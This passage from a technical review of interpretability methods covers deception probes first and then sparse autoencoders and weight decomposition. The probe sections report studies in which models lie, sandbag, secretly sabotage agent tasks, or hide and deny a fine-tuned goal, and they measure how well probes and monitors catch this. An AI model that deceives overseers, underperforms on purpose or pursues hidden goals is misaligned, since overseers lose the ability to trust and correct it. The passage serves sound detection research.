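Deception probes have also struggled with lies unlike those in their training data. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that each model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. When the original models were prompted to lie, detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance. On the fine-tuned models, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this method had an advantage because the models were selected for reasoning that showed the belief.

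SAE features don't fix this. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared the same probes on dense and sparse inputs from Gemma-2-27B. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC of their logistic probes. For the last column, they asked the model whether its answer had been deceptive and trained a dense probe on half of the test set.

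| Kind of lie tested | Dense | SAE features | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribing itself, as instructed | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The last column suggests that much of the relevant information was present but that the probes had learned the wrong direction for it. Moustafa and colleagues did not measure false-positive rates, but the dense probe must have flagged more than a quarter of the honest answers, because it caught 93% of lies of the first kind with an AUROC of 0.67.

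In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on deceptive role-play. It scored 0.706 on a false report about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They then searched the 100 largest principal components of the training activations for the subset that would transfer best. They used labelled examples of the new deception to guide the search, but still trained the probe's weights only on the role-play data. Around 15 components were enough to raise the scores to 0.929 and 0.832.

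A deployed detector wouldn't have those examples, so Yoo and Skapars tried choosing components by their meaning. A language model read the texts at each end of a component, described the contrast, and rated how well the component would generalise. The 19 highest-rated components gave 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 78% and 25% of the gap to the best subset. This partly supports the idea that interpretable features generalise better, but the evidence is from one model and one training set, and the components came from variance in the deception data, not from an SAE.

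### Larger datasets and the FIBS probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS* by training probes on far more varied data. The FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In each deceptive transcript, the assistant contradicts something established earlier in the conversation, for example by giving a false answer and then replying "Yes" when asked whether it was accurate. Each label can be determined from the transcript alone, so the same data can be used to train a probe for any competent model.

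The probes included ensembles of simple ones and larger designs that combine many tokens and layers. The researchers could score a response by adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probe's outputs for the answers "Yes" and "No".

The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second task alongside the one the user had requested. The best probe AUROCs were 0.987 in the SHADE-Arena test environment and 0.980 in BashArena, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language models that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. At a 1% false-positive rate on the largest Qwen3.5 model, the share of steps flagged after sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe than for a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. The researchers set the threshold for that false-positive rate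 on the test data, which a deployed monitor can't do, and they warn that false positives may still be a problem in practice.

They also tested denials of hidden goals. Lies of this kind can't be identified from the text alone, because the same denial may be honest from another model. For five of eight fine-tuned models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues, whose probes had done poorly on them. Some of the apparent improvement may be due to the change of measure, since balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold.

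The subject model's own output probabilities contained much of the same information. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether the denial was truthful and compared its probability of admitting the lie with its probability of denying it. This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, versus 0.908 for the most flexible probe. In the sabotage tests, the probe added more information beyond the output probabilities.

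One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of its denials to free users. An auditor who asked as a free user would therefore have missed the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona shown to free users might not "believe" it has the goal.

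### Concepts a probe can read but the model may not use

The main objection to probes is that a probe may read something the model doesn't use, as in the two-number example. Joshi and colleagues point out that probes along many different directions can be equally accurate, so accuracy can't show which direction the model uses.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements. They used a probe direction that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked an SAE's features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

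When they removed the 16 features closest to the probe, the model's answer flipped on 6.1% of statements. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped it on 12.1%, and removing 16 random features flipped it on 0.8%. Removing the features closest to the probe changed the probe's output more than removing the shared features did, even though it flipped fewer answers.

But removing the whole probe direction did change behaviour, flipping 18.1% of answers. The mismatch came partly from ranking features by direction alone, which ignores how active they are. Selecting features by a method that included activity flipped 17.6%, again with 16 features. So the experiment shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter, but not that the information the probe detects has no effect on the model's answers.

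Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In a run on 800 statements, it changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. A causal "truth" direction may therefore push the model towards saying "True" without controlling whether it lies.

The *AgentDecept* probe shows that a detector can perform well using correlation alone. Google's Gemini produced the transcripts, and the researchers replayed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to get activations for the probe. Those activations can't have caused Gemini's behaviour, but the probe still ranked deceptive transcripts well. However, such a detector can't catch a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript.

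The missing causal link matters more when the correlation could break. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a study of four models in which reinforcement learning reduced a probe's average AUROC on unfamiliar data to 0.376, even though the training never used the probe. The missing link also matters if someone wants to change behaviour by steering along the probe's direction, as AxBench found, or to argue from a low score that a model is safe. Cooney and colleagues think current lie detectors could still contribute to audits alongside other evidence, but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

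### The cost of needing labels

A probe can fail even when the model clearly represents the right concept, if the labels don't distinguish that concept from another. Jayabahu showed this with a game in which the prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1. Training rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling an ally the true number and a rival the other number.

A probe trained to read the number using only conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means it ranked them almost perfectly in reverse. The true number and the answer the model should give are always the same with allies, so the training labels fit both, but the two are opposites with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

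Someone who saw only the score of 0.006 might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. The game is artificial, and the second probe may have done better just by reading a copy of the number, which the prompt states. It also had about twice as many training examples. Even so, the result shows why examples of honest behaviour aren't enough to train a truth probe for use on deceptive behaviour.

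Researchers disagree about how specific the labels should be. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that choosing the best single one raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best one for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain relies on picking probes after seeing the results, but in synthetic tests, probes designed for a known kind of deception often did better too. Moustafa and colleagues likewise found that a mix of three kinds of lie was never the best training set. FIBS is evidence for the opposite view, since its probes were still improving at about 153,000 varied examples, but that is over a hundred times as much data as Moustafa and colleagues used.

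Even the FIBS probes worked better when the researchers knew what to look for. In BashArena, vaguer questions caused false alarms during long tasks, so they asked the agent whether it had taken actions "towards a hidden side task".

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, which varied examples may not prevent. When activations represent more concepts than they have dimensions, different combinations can produce the same activation, so no linear rule can tell them apart.

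SAEs regain an advantage when there are no examples of the bad behaviour. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe text and flag whatever looks unusual. Switching from raw activations to SAE features raised one method's average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. That is well below what the best probes achieve with good labels, but a developer could use such a detector before anyone knows which behaviour to look for.

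## Sparse autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output

Selecting SAE features by their effect on the output can't help if the dictionary lacks the right features. In 2024, Braun and colleagues therefore trained SAEs to keep the subject model's output unchanged instead of copying its activations, and called this end-to-end training. They kept the model's parameters fixed, whereas a related end-to-end method from 2023 had to retrain the language model along with the sparse dictionary to work well.

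### Three training losses

As before, x is the activation at the layer under study, f is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the SAE's approximation of x. Let y be the model's original next-token distribution and ŷ the distribution it produces when x̂ replaces x. Braun and colleagues compared three losses:

local = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

end-to-end = KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖f‖₁

end-to-end with downstream reconstruction = KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖f‖₁ + (β/(L − l)) Σ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖²

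The local loss is the standard one for SAEs. The end-to-end loss replaces its reconstruction error with the KL divergence. The downstream reconstruction loss adds a penalty for changing the activations at later layers, but still has no term for reconstructing x itself. Here xₖ is the original activation at layer k, x̂ₖ is the activation there when the SAE is in place, and the sum runs over the layers after the SAE, which sits at layer l of L. The researcher sets the constant β.

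Each training step starts with an ordinary run of GPT-2 small on 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each. The training program records x for every token, along with the output y. The SAE turns each x into feature strengths and uses those to produce x̂. The model runs again from that layer onward with x̂ in place of x, which gives ŷ. The program computes the loss, works backwards through the later layers to find how each SAE parameter affects it, and adjusts the SAE but not the model.

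Because the error signal passes through the later layers, the end-to-end loss penalizes a mistake according to its effect on the model's output. For small errors, the KL divergence behaves like a squared error that weights each direction by how strongly it affects the output, whereas the local loss weights all directions equally. In the two-number example, the end-to-end loss would give the first number no weight.

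### Results on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues judged each SAE by how much it raised the model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.139 on their test text. An increase of 0.145 means p falls by about 13% on a typical token.

The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 that raise the loss by similar amounts. A feature counts as live if it activates at least once in 500,000 tokens.

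| Training loss | Active features per token | Live features | Increase in model's loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

With the same number of active features, both kinds of end-to-end SAE increased the model's loss by less than 45% of the increase from local SAEs. Local SAEs did not noticeably improve with a larger dictionary (76,800 features instead of 46,080) or twice as much training text. Results at layers 2 and 10 were similar. Across the three layers, end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

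The reduction in live features is harder to interpret. A higher learning rate lowers the number of live features in any of these SAEs with little downside, and larger gradients seem to have the same effect. At layer 6, the gradients were about 27 times larger with downstream reconstruction than with the local loss. Part of the drop from 26,000 to 15,000 may therefore come from larger training steps rather than a better choice of features.

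The dictionaries also contained different kinds of features. The local SAE had separate features for the word "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "Posted by", while the SAE with downstream reconstruction had features for "by" that covered many contexts. At layer 10, the local SAE had a cluster of 593 features related to the large but unimportant direction described earlier, and the SAE with downstream reconstruction had only two features in that region. But output-based training didn't always merge features. At layer 6, a region made up mostly of features for the marker between documents held 48 features from the SAE with downstream reconstruction and two from the local SAE.

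Broader features help someone who wants a short account of how the model predicts ordinary text. But an auditor may want finer distinctions, since a difference that hardly affects how the model predicts web text could matter in another setting.

The broader features were no harder to understand. Braun and colleagues scored about 200 features from each SAE with a description test like the one explained earlier. Local SAEs and those with downstream reconstruction scored about the same when they used similar numbers of active features. Among SAEs that raised the model's loss by similar amounts, those with downstream reconstruction scored 0.10 higher than local ones at layer 6 and 0.08 higher at layer 2, with no clear difference at layer 10. The researchers also tested whether the model still preferred the correct singular or plural verb with each SAE in place, and no kind of SAE was consistently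 best.

### Reaching the same output by a different path

The main weakness of the end-to-end loss is that it depends only on the model's final output. Suppose the activation in the two-number example has a third entry that is always zero in the real model, and a later layer would respond to this entry exactly as it responds to the second. An SAE could then set the second entry to zero and write its value into the third. The model's output would be unchanged on every prompt, so the KL divergence would be zero, but the dictionary would contain a direction that the model never uses.

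Braun and colleagues found signs of this problem in GPT-2 small. The end-to-end SAE at layer 6 matched the local SAE on the model's loss, but it left the activations at every later layer much further from the originals. Part of the difference was in length. Excluding the first token of each text, the end-to-end SAE's outputs were on average 31% as long as the original activations, against 92% for the local SAE. GPT-2 rescales activations before its components use them, so a short vector can produce nearly the same output as a long one. But each later layer adds its own result to the activation, and that result has more influence when the activation is shorter. Correcting for length greatly improved the match, but the end-to-end SAE was still the worst match of the three SAEs at later layers.

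The features also depended on the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the choice of training text. The researchers trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed and looked for each feature's closest match in the other dictionary. Two local SAEs learned similar features, but two end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones, even though they performed about equally well. Many dictionaries can evidently preserve the same output, so a feature's presence in one of them is weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction.

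Downstream reconstruction fixes much of this. The activations at later layers were about as close to the originals as with the local SAE, and the features were similar across seeds. But at the SAE's own layer, the outputs were still only 56% as long as the originals. Some features also had directions very different from any in the local SAE's dictionary. These could be important features that the local SAE misses or remaining effects of the pathway problem, and it isn't clear from the comparison which they are.

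The extra term also brings back some of the bias towards large directions. Later layers mostly add to an activation without erasing what was there, so the term would penalize a value written into the wrong entry. But it also rewards the SAE for copying a large value that doesn't affect the output, because that value persists into later layers too. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that downstream reconstruction may encourage less important features. Their clearest example of an SAE discarding a large, unimportant direction comes from layer 10, where they set β to 0.05, compared with 2.5 at layers 2 and 6.

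### Optimising the measure of success

Braun and colleagues answered the objection from Goodhart's law by arguing that better explanations account for more of a network's performance. They also used the interpretability scores as a check, since the SAEs had not been trained to do well on them.

The experiment with random seeds suggests that a dictionary doesn't have to be good to preserve the output, which weakens their argument. Korznikov and colleagues found further evidence of this using SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at random values. When inserted into the model, these SAEs gave a cross-entropy loss and KL divergence close to those of fully trained ones. They were trained on reconstruction, so the result doesn't directly test end-to-end SAEs, but it does show that preserving the output well doesn't establish that an SAE has learned the model's features.

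The choice of output measure matters too, because a model's output can change even when its cross-entropy loss stays low. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to pick, for each token, the layer that mattered most to the prediction, and trained a single SAE to reconstruct the selected activations. Putting its reconstructions into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lowered the model's loss by 0.20, but the KL divergence from the original output was 495 on the paper's scale, compared with 109 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Fine-tuning the decoder with a KL term then cut the divergence to 98 but left the loss 0.07 above the original model's.

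Zeng and colleagues see the lower loss as a benefit of removing parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. But for someone studying the original model, the lower loss is a distortion. An auditor needs a tool that preserves the model's mistakes, which is a reason to train on the KL divergence rather than the loss for the correct token.

### A short fine-tune after reconstruction training

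Later researchers extended end-to-end training to transcoders, which imitate a component's computation instead of copying an activation, and looked for ways to reduce the computation it requires for SAEs. Ordinary SAE training can run the subject model only up to the layer under study, then store the activations, shuffle them and reuse them for several SAEs. End-to-end training has to run the whole model at every step. Karvonen (2025) estimated in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that collecting activations for six SAEs at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much computation with end-to-end training as with ordinary training.

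Karvonen proposed training on reconstruction for most of the run and switching to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5 to 10% of a typical run:

loss = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α·KL)

The program resets α for each batch to the squared error divided by the KL divergence, so that both terms have the same size. It treats α as a constant when computing the SAE's gradients. Without this, one term could dominate the other, since the ratio between them ranged from about 50 to 1,000 across models and layers.

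The fine-tune closed 20 to 50% of the gap between the model's original loss and its loss with the SAE inserted. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training for SAEs with 40, 80 and 160 active features, in about half the time. It did worse with 20 active features, where it hadn't fully converged. The end-to-end SAEs in this comparison also trained on a mixture of KL divergence and squared error, so the comparison doesn't cover end-to-end training on KL divergence alone.

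Keeping the squared error in the training objective appears to have little effect on the model's loss. When Karvonen fine-tuned on the KL divergence alone, the model's loss was almost the same but the reconstructions were much worse. The mixed objective should therefore leave less room for alternative pathways, because it keeps x̂ close to x from the start.

In another of Karvonen's experiments, a very small, rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights gave more than half the benefit of fine-tuning all of them. Small networks added after the SAE gave about 60% of the benefit, but they added almost nothing when the SAE had already been fully fine-tuned. Karvonen concludes that reconstruction SAEs share a simple error that several methods can fix. If so, much of the improvement in the model's loss may come from correcting that error rather than from finding better features.

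Fine-tuning had mixed results on SAEBench. It made SAEs with ReLU encoders better at detecting concepts from single features and at editing one fact about a city without changing others, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less. They improved at removing misleading correlations but got worse at editing facts and at unlearning, which means making a model forget chosen knowledge.

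SAEs trained end to end from the start did notably worse on several of these tests than SAEs trained on reconstruction, despite similar cross-entropy losses. Karvonen suggests this may be because end-to-end training can't shuffle activations, so the SAE trains on neighbouring tokens from the same text. Raising the batch size from 2 to 32 during fine-tuning made little difference, which is weak evidence against this explanation. The end-to-end features may instead be closer to the model's own computation but harder to match to human concepts. SAEBench can't settle this, because most of its tests start from concepts people chose.

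### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a finished SAE fixed and adjusted the language model around it. Their method is LoRA, which adds a small correction to each of the model's weight matrices:

Wx becomes Wx + ABx

A and B are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W. Training adjusts only A and B to reduce the KL divergence between the original model's output and the adapted model's output with the SAE inserted.

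Adapting the model with LoRA on 15 million tokens closed 30 to 55% of the gap in loss for published SAEs on Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting every later layer, which fits Karvonen's finding that the error is simple. On Gemma-2-2B, LoRA reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, while end-to-end training took 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, end-to-end training reached a lower loss than LoRA did, and may still have been improving when the researchers stopped it.

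LoRA helped most when several SAEs were in the model at once, which is necessary for tracing how features at one layer affect features at another. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the model's loss from 7.83 to 2.78. Chen and colleagues also checked for the pathway problem and found that, with a single SAE in place, activations at later layers were slightly closer to the original model's after adaptation than before. Scores rose on most of the SAEBench tests they ran, and steering with four features for subjects such as San Francisco and Covid-19 became slightly more effective.

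A drawback of this method is that the features describe the adapted model, which nobody else uses. Chen and colleagues respond that inserting an SAE alters the model anyway, and that LoRA brings the combination closer to the original. LoRA does this on average over the training text. In a model being audited, however, the adapters could change a behaviour that ordinary text rarely triggers, and the KL divergence on that text would barely increase. Adaptation mostly preserved general abilities, but with the SAE removed, the adapted 9-billion-parameter model scored 68.8 on the knowledge test MMLU, down from 70.0.

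Karvonen compared fine-tuning the SAE with adapting the model on Gemma-2-2B. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting all of the model's layers, and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. It also leaves the model unchanged, so it looks like the better default for safety work.

### Safety tests of output-preserving SAEs

Braun et al., Karvonen, and Chen et al. did not test whether their SAEs help detect deception or find hidden goals. Karvonen's unlearning test comes closest, because a developer might want a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning made TopK SAEs worse at unlearning. Chen et al. left that test out. They used TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but only to check that adaptation hadn't damaged the model's general abilities.

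Zeng and colleagues ran a test more directly related to safety, using the SAE trained for reconstruction rather than the version fine-tuned with a KL term. They found features that were more active on either helpful or harmful answers, changed those features while the model wrote, and had GPT-4o compare each new answer with the original. GPT-4o preferred the new answer 62.5% of the time when they amplified helpful features and 62.9% when they suppressed harmful ones. It preferred the new answer about 35% of the time when they suppressed helpful features or amplified harmful ones. When they amplified helpful features from an ordinary TopK SAE, it preferred the new answer 26% of the time. These results support their way of choosing layers but provide little evidence about output-preserving training.

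A proper test would compare the losses on a model with a planted goal. The result would probably depend on whether the SAEs' training text included cases where the goal changes the model's predictions.

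## Splitting a model's weights by what can be removed

An SAE is a separate network inserted into the subject model, so even one that preserves the output may do so through computations the model doesn't normally use. Ablation-based parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into pieces. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. A second network predicts which pieces an input needs, and the training objective tests these predictions by intervention, removing the other pieces and measuring how much the model's output changes.

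### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices, each of which turns an activation x into a new vector Wx. The newer decomposition methods write each matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which are the simplest kind:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece computes the weighted sum v·x and adds that multiple of u to the result, so it reads one direction and writes another. For example, a piece might read a direction for the Eiffel Tower and write one that makes "Paris" more likely. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent computations in superposition.

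Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the earliest of these methods, used components that were each as big as the whole network, so 100 components took 100 times as much memory as the network itself. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered, kept a fixed number of them, and trained those to reproduce the output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that APD also found the known mechanisms of toy networks only for a narrow range of settings, including the number of components to keep, and that gradients often misjudge the effect of removing something.

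Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) uses rank-one pieces and replaces APD's gradient estimates with a trained predictor and random removals. It recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones that APD struggled with.

In April 2026, a team led by researchers at the company Goodfire applied a successor method to a complete language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) calls the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) because it also searches for the most damaging removals.

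### Four requirements and their loss terms

The predictor gives every piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. If g is 0, removing all or part of the piece should leave the output unchanged, and if g is 1, the piece must stay. SPD used a tiny separate predictor for each piece, while VPD uses one eight-layer transformer that reads activations from the whole subject model.

VPD trains the pieces and the predictor together to meet four requirements:

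- The pieces sum to the model's weights. The loss includes the average squared entry of Δ, the part of each matrix that the pieces leave out.
- Each input needs few pieces. The loss adds up gᵖ over all pieces and averages the total over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the total closer to a count of the needed pieces.
- Any set of pieces that includes the needed ones is enough. Training removes varying amounts of the other pieces, and of Δ, and penalises the KL divergence between the original output and the new one. One loss term uses random removals and another uses adversarial ones.
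- Each piece is simple. The rank-one form guarantees part of this, and an extra penalty discourages pieces that many tokens need.

The extra penalty discourages a single rank-one piece from combining unrelated mechanisms. Suppose two mechanisms are each needed on a different four tokens. The penalty on the number of needed pieces is 8 whether the mechanisms share a piece or have one each. Before scaling, the extra penalty is s·log₂(1 + s) for a piece needed on s tokens. This gives 25.4 for a shared piece and 18.6 for two separate ones, so the extra penalty pushes training towards splitting them. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed pieces that took part in two unrelated computations, one when v·x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

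### Two pieces that cancel

The requirement applies to any set of pieces, so two pieces can fail it even if removing both leaves the output unchanged. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a score of 3 before turning scores into probabilities, and two pieces contribute +5 and −5 to that score. Removing both leaves it at 3, but removing only the first lowers it to −2, and removing only the second raises it to 8.

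A test that removed all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once would find no change, so the predictor could mark both pieces as unneeded. Someone who relied on that and edited only one of them would unexpectedly change the model's behavior.

SPD's random removals catch the mistake. They multiply each piece by a number m, called a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. If both pieces have an importance of 0, the score becomes 3 + 5m₁ − 5m₂. The two masks rarely match, so the score is off by 1.67 on average, and the loss rises. Setting both importances to 1 fixes both masks at 1 and removes the error. Raising only one importance still leaves an error, because the other mask varies.

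When there are many pieces, random removals can greatly underestimate the worst case. If 100 such pairs each contribute +0.5 and −0.5, the random errors mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 2, but keeping every positive piece and removing every negative one would shift it by 50. VPD searches for such combinations by adjusting r step by step to increase the KL divergence, while training the pieces and the predictor to reduce it. When the pieces were trained without this search, Bushnaq and colleagues could find removals that made the output worse than random guessing.

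Testing many combinations also prevents training from building a lookup table, in which each training text has its own piece that gives the right output when all the others are off. Such pieces would reveal nothing about how the model works. A lookup table would fail under VPD because pieces made for other texts would often be partly on and would spoil the output.

The choice of test also affects what a researcher concludes about a particular prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model closes the bracket in "< u , v". Fourteen pieces were enough to predict ">" with all the others off, but the prediction failed completely under adversarial removals. For a nearly identical prompt, the set they found using adversarial removals had 162 pieces.

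But an unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test. In superposition, mechanisms that an input doesn't use still add small amounts of interference, which normally cancel out. An adversary could break a good decomposition by keeping only the interference of one sign. For evaluation, VPD therefore makes the adversary use the same r for a piece on every text in a batch, which lets it exploit systematic faults but not the interference in a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging by the removals a researcher might realistically make.

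### Decomposing a 67-million-parameter model

The subject model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embedding table. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which remained in use after training. The model needs an average of 205 of those, or about 2%, to process a token.

The table shows the model's cross-entropy loss with different pieces in place and Δ left out. The last column gives the point in training when the original model had the same loss.

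| Pieces in place | Model's loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

So the needed pieces alone perform about as well as the original model did 12% of the way through its training. That is a substantial loss, though an SAE with 16 million features reached only 10% on the same measure when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The two models differ too much for a close comparison.

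Adversarial removals do far more damage. The KL divergence is 0.83 after 20 adversarial steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, whereas assigning every token the same probability would give at most 10.8. The requirement that any set containing the needed pieces is enough therefore holds only against a fairly weak adversary.

VPD can also decompose attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. SAEs and similar tools have struggled to do this. Attention layers consist of several units called heads, which researchers usually study one at a time, but most VPD pieces span several heads. In one layer, two pieces that were active on nearly every token together made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing one of the pieces sharply reduced that attention.

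### Comparison with transcoders

The other part of a layer, the MLP, processes each token separately. A transcoder is a sparse network that takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features. A per-layer transcoder does this for one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Researchers normally train both kinds to reconstruct activations.

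Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the model's loss rose. For a given number of active pieces or features, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder did, under three ways of counting. But VPD had been trained on the model's output, unlike these transcoders. When they trained transcoders end to end on the KL divergence, the best ones did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for.

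The end-to-end transcoders did much worse when those conditions changed. When all four MLPs are replaced, each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations (clean inputs) or activations that contain earlier transcoders' errors. Researchers can also replace one MLP at a time. The table shows how much per-layer transcoders increase the model's loss.

| Training condition | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
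|---|---|---|
| Inputs with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, with clean inputs |
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, with earlier errors |
| One MLP at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four replaced |

VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all three tests. Cross-layer transcoders were as fragile as per-layer ones. Transcoders trained on inputs with errors evidently learned to compensate for those errors as well as imitate the MLPs. This is another case of reaching the right output through a different computation.

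Bushnaq and colleagues attribute VPD's stability partly to its use of the model's own weights. They also note that VPD masks random subsets of matrices during training, so its training included conditions resembling all three tests. Training transcoders on a mixture of the three conditions would help separate these explanations.

To compare interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several texts that activated a piece or feature, plus one intruder that didn't, and asked it to find the intruder. VPD pieces scored about as well as transcoders trained on reconstruction and better than those trained end to end. That result depended on ignoring importances below 0.1, because including them drastically lowered VPD's scores. Ignoring them seems reasonable, since pieces with such small importances hardly affected the model's loss.

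VPD also avoided the feature splitting that larger dictionaries tend to cause. When the researchers increased the number of available pieces from half the original number to four times it, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

A comparison of directions seems to support this, but it is weaker evidence. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in a larger one, while only 2.7% of VPD pieces did. But even VPD runs that differ only in random seed don't match each other closely. The average cosine similarity between a piece's direction and its best match in another run was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained on reconstruction and 0.44 for those trained end to end. With so few close matches, pieces would rarely have more than one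 even if VPD did split features.

The variation between seeds also makes it harder to claim that VPD finds the model's true mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, an auditor would have to check that a conclusion holds across several of them.

### Editing the weights by hand

If the pieces are real parts of the model's computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":-(" but hardly active on the same character elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

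The edit worked, though ordinary fine-tuning could make the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers compared the edit with LoRA adapters trained to make the same change while leaving nearby tokens alone. Adapters trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit on nearby tokens but larger ones across other text. Adapters trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects on both. The examples came from places where the chosen piece was important, so fine-tuning also relied on the decomposition to find its data. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a task that suited the method.

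Other experiments decompose a model on only a few inputs, which takes much less compute. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied an extended version of SPD to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing one or two of the resulting directions made the model much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on unrelated examples.

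But so little text doesn't determine how the pieces should respond to other text. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) therefore adds a second stream of ordinary text. A catch-all component holding the rest of the weights stays fully on for ordinary text, but an adversary can remove it on the target text, so the pieces have to reproduce the model's output without it.

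Their most convincing test used a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing the pieces specific to these completions erased both and barely changed the model's predictions on other text (KL divergence below 0.01). When the ordinary text was left out of training, the same kind of edit had large side effects. The researchers then swapped the write directions within two pairs of pieces, and the model imported numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np". The pieces hadn't been trained to work under such a swap, so this is better evidence of faithfulness than a low loss. But they tried the swap only on those two pairs, chosen in advance, and short memorised phrases are easy cases.

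### Larger models, cost and safety

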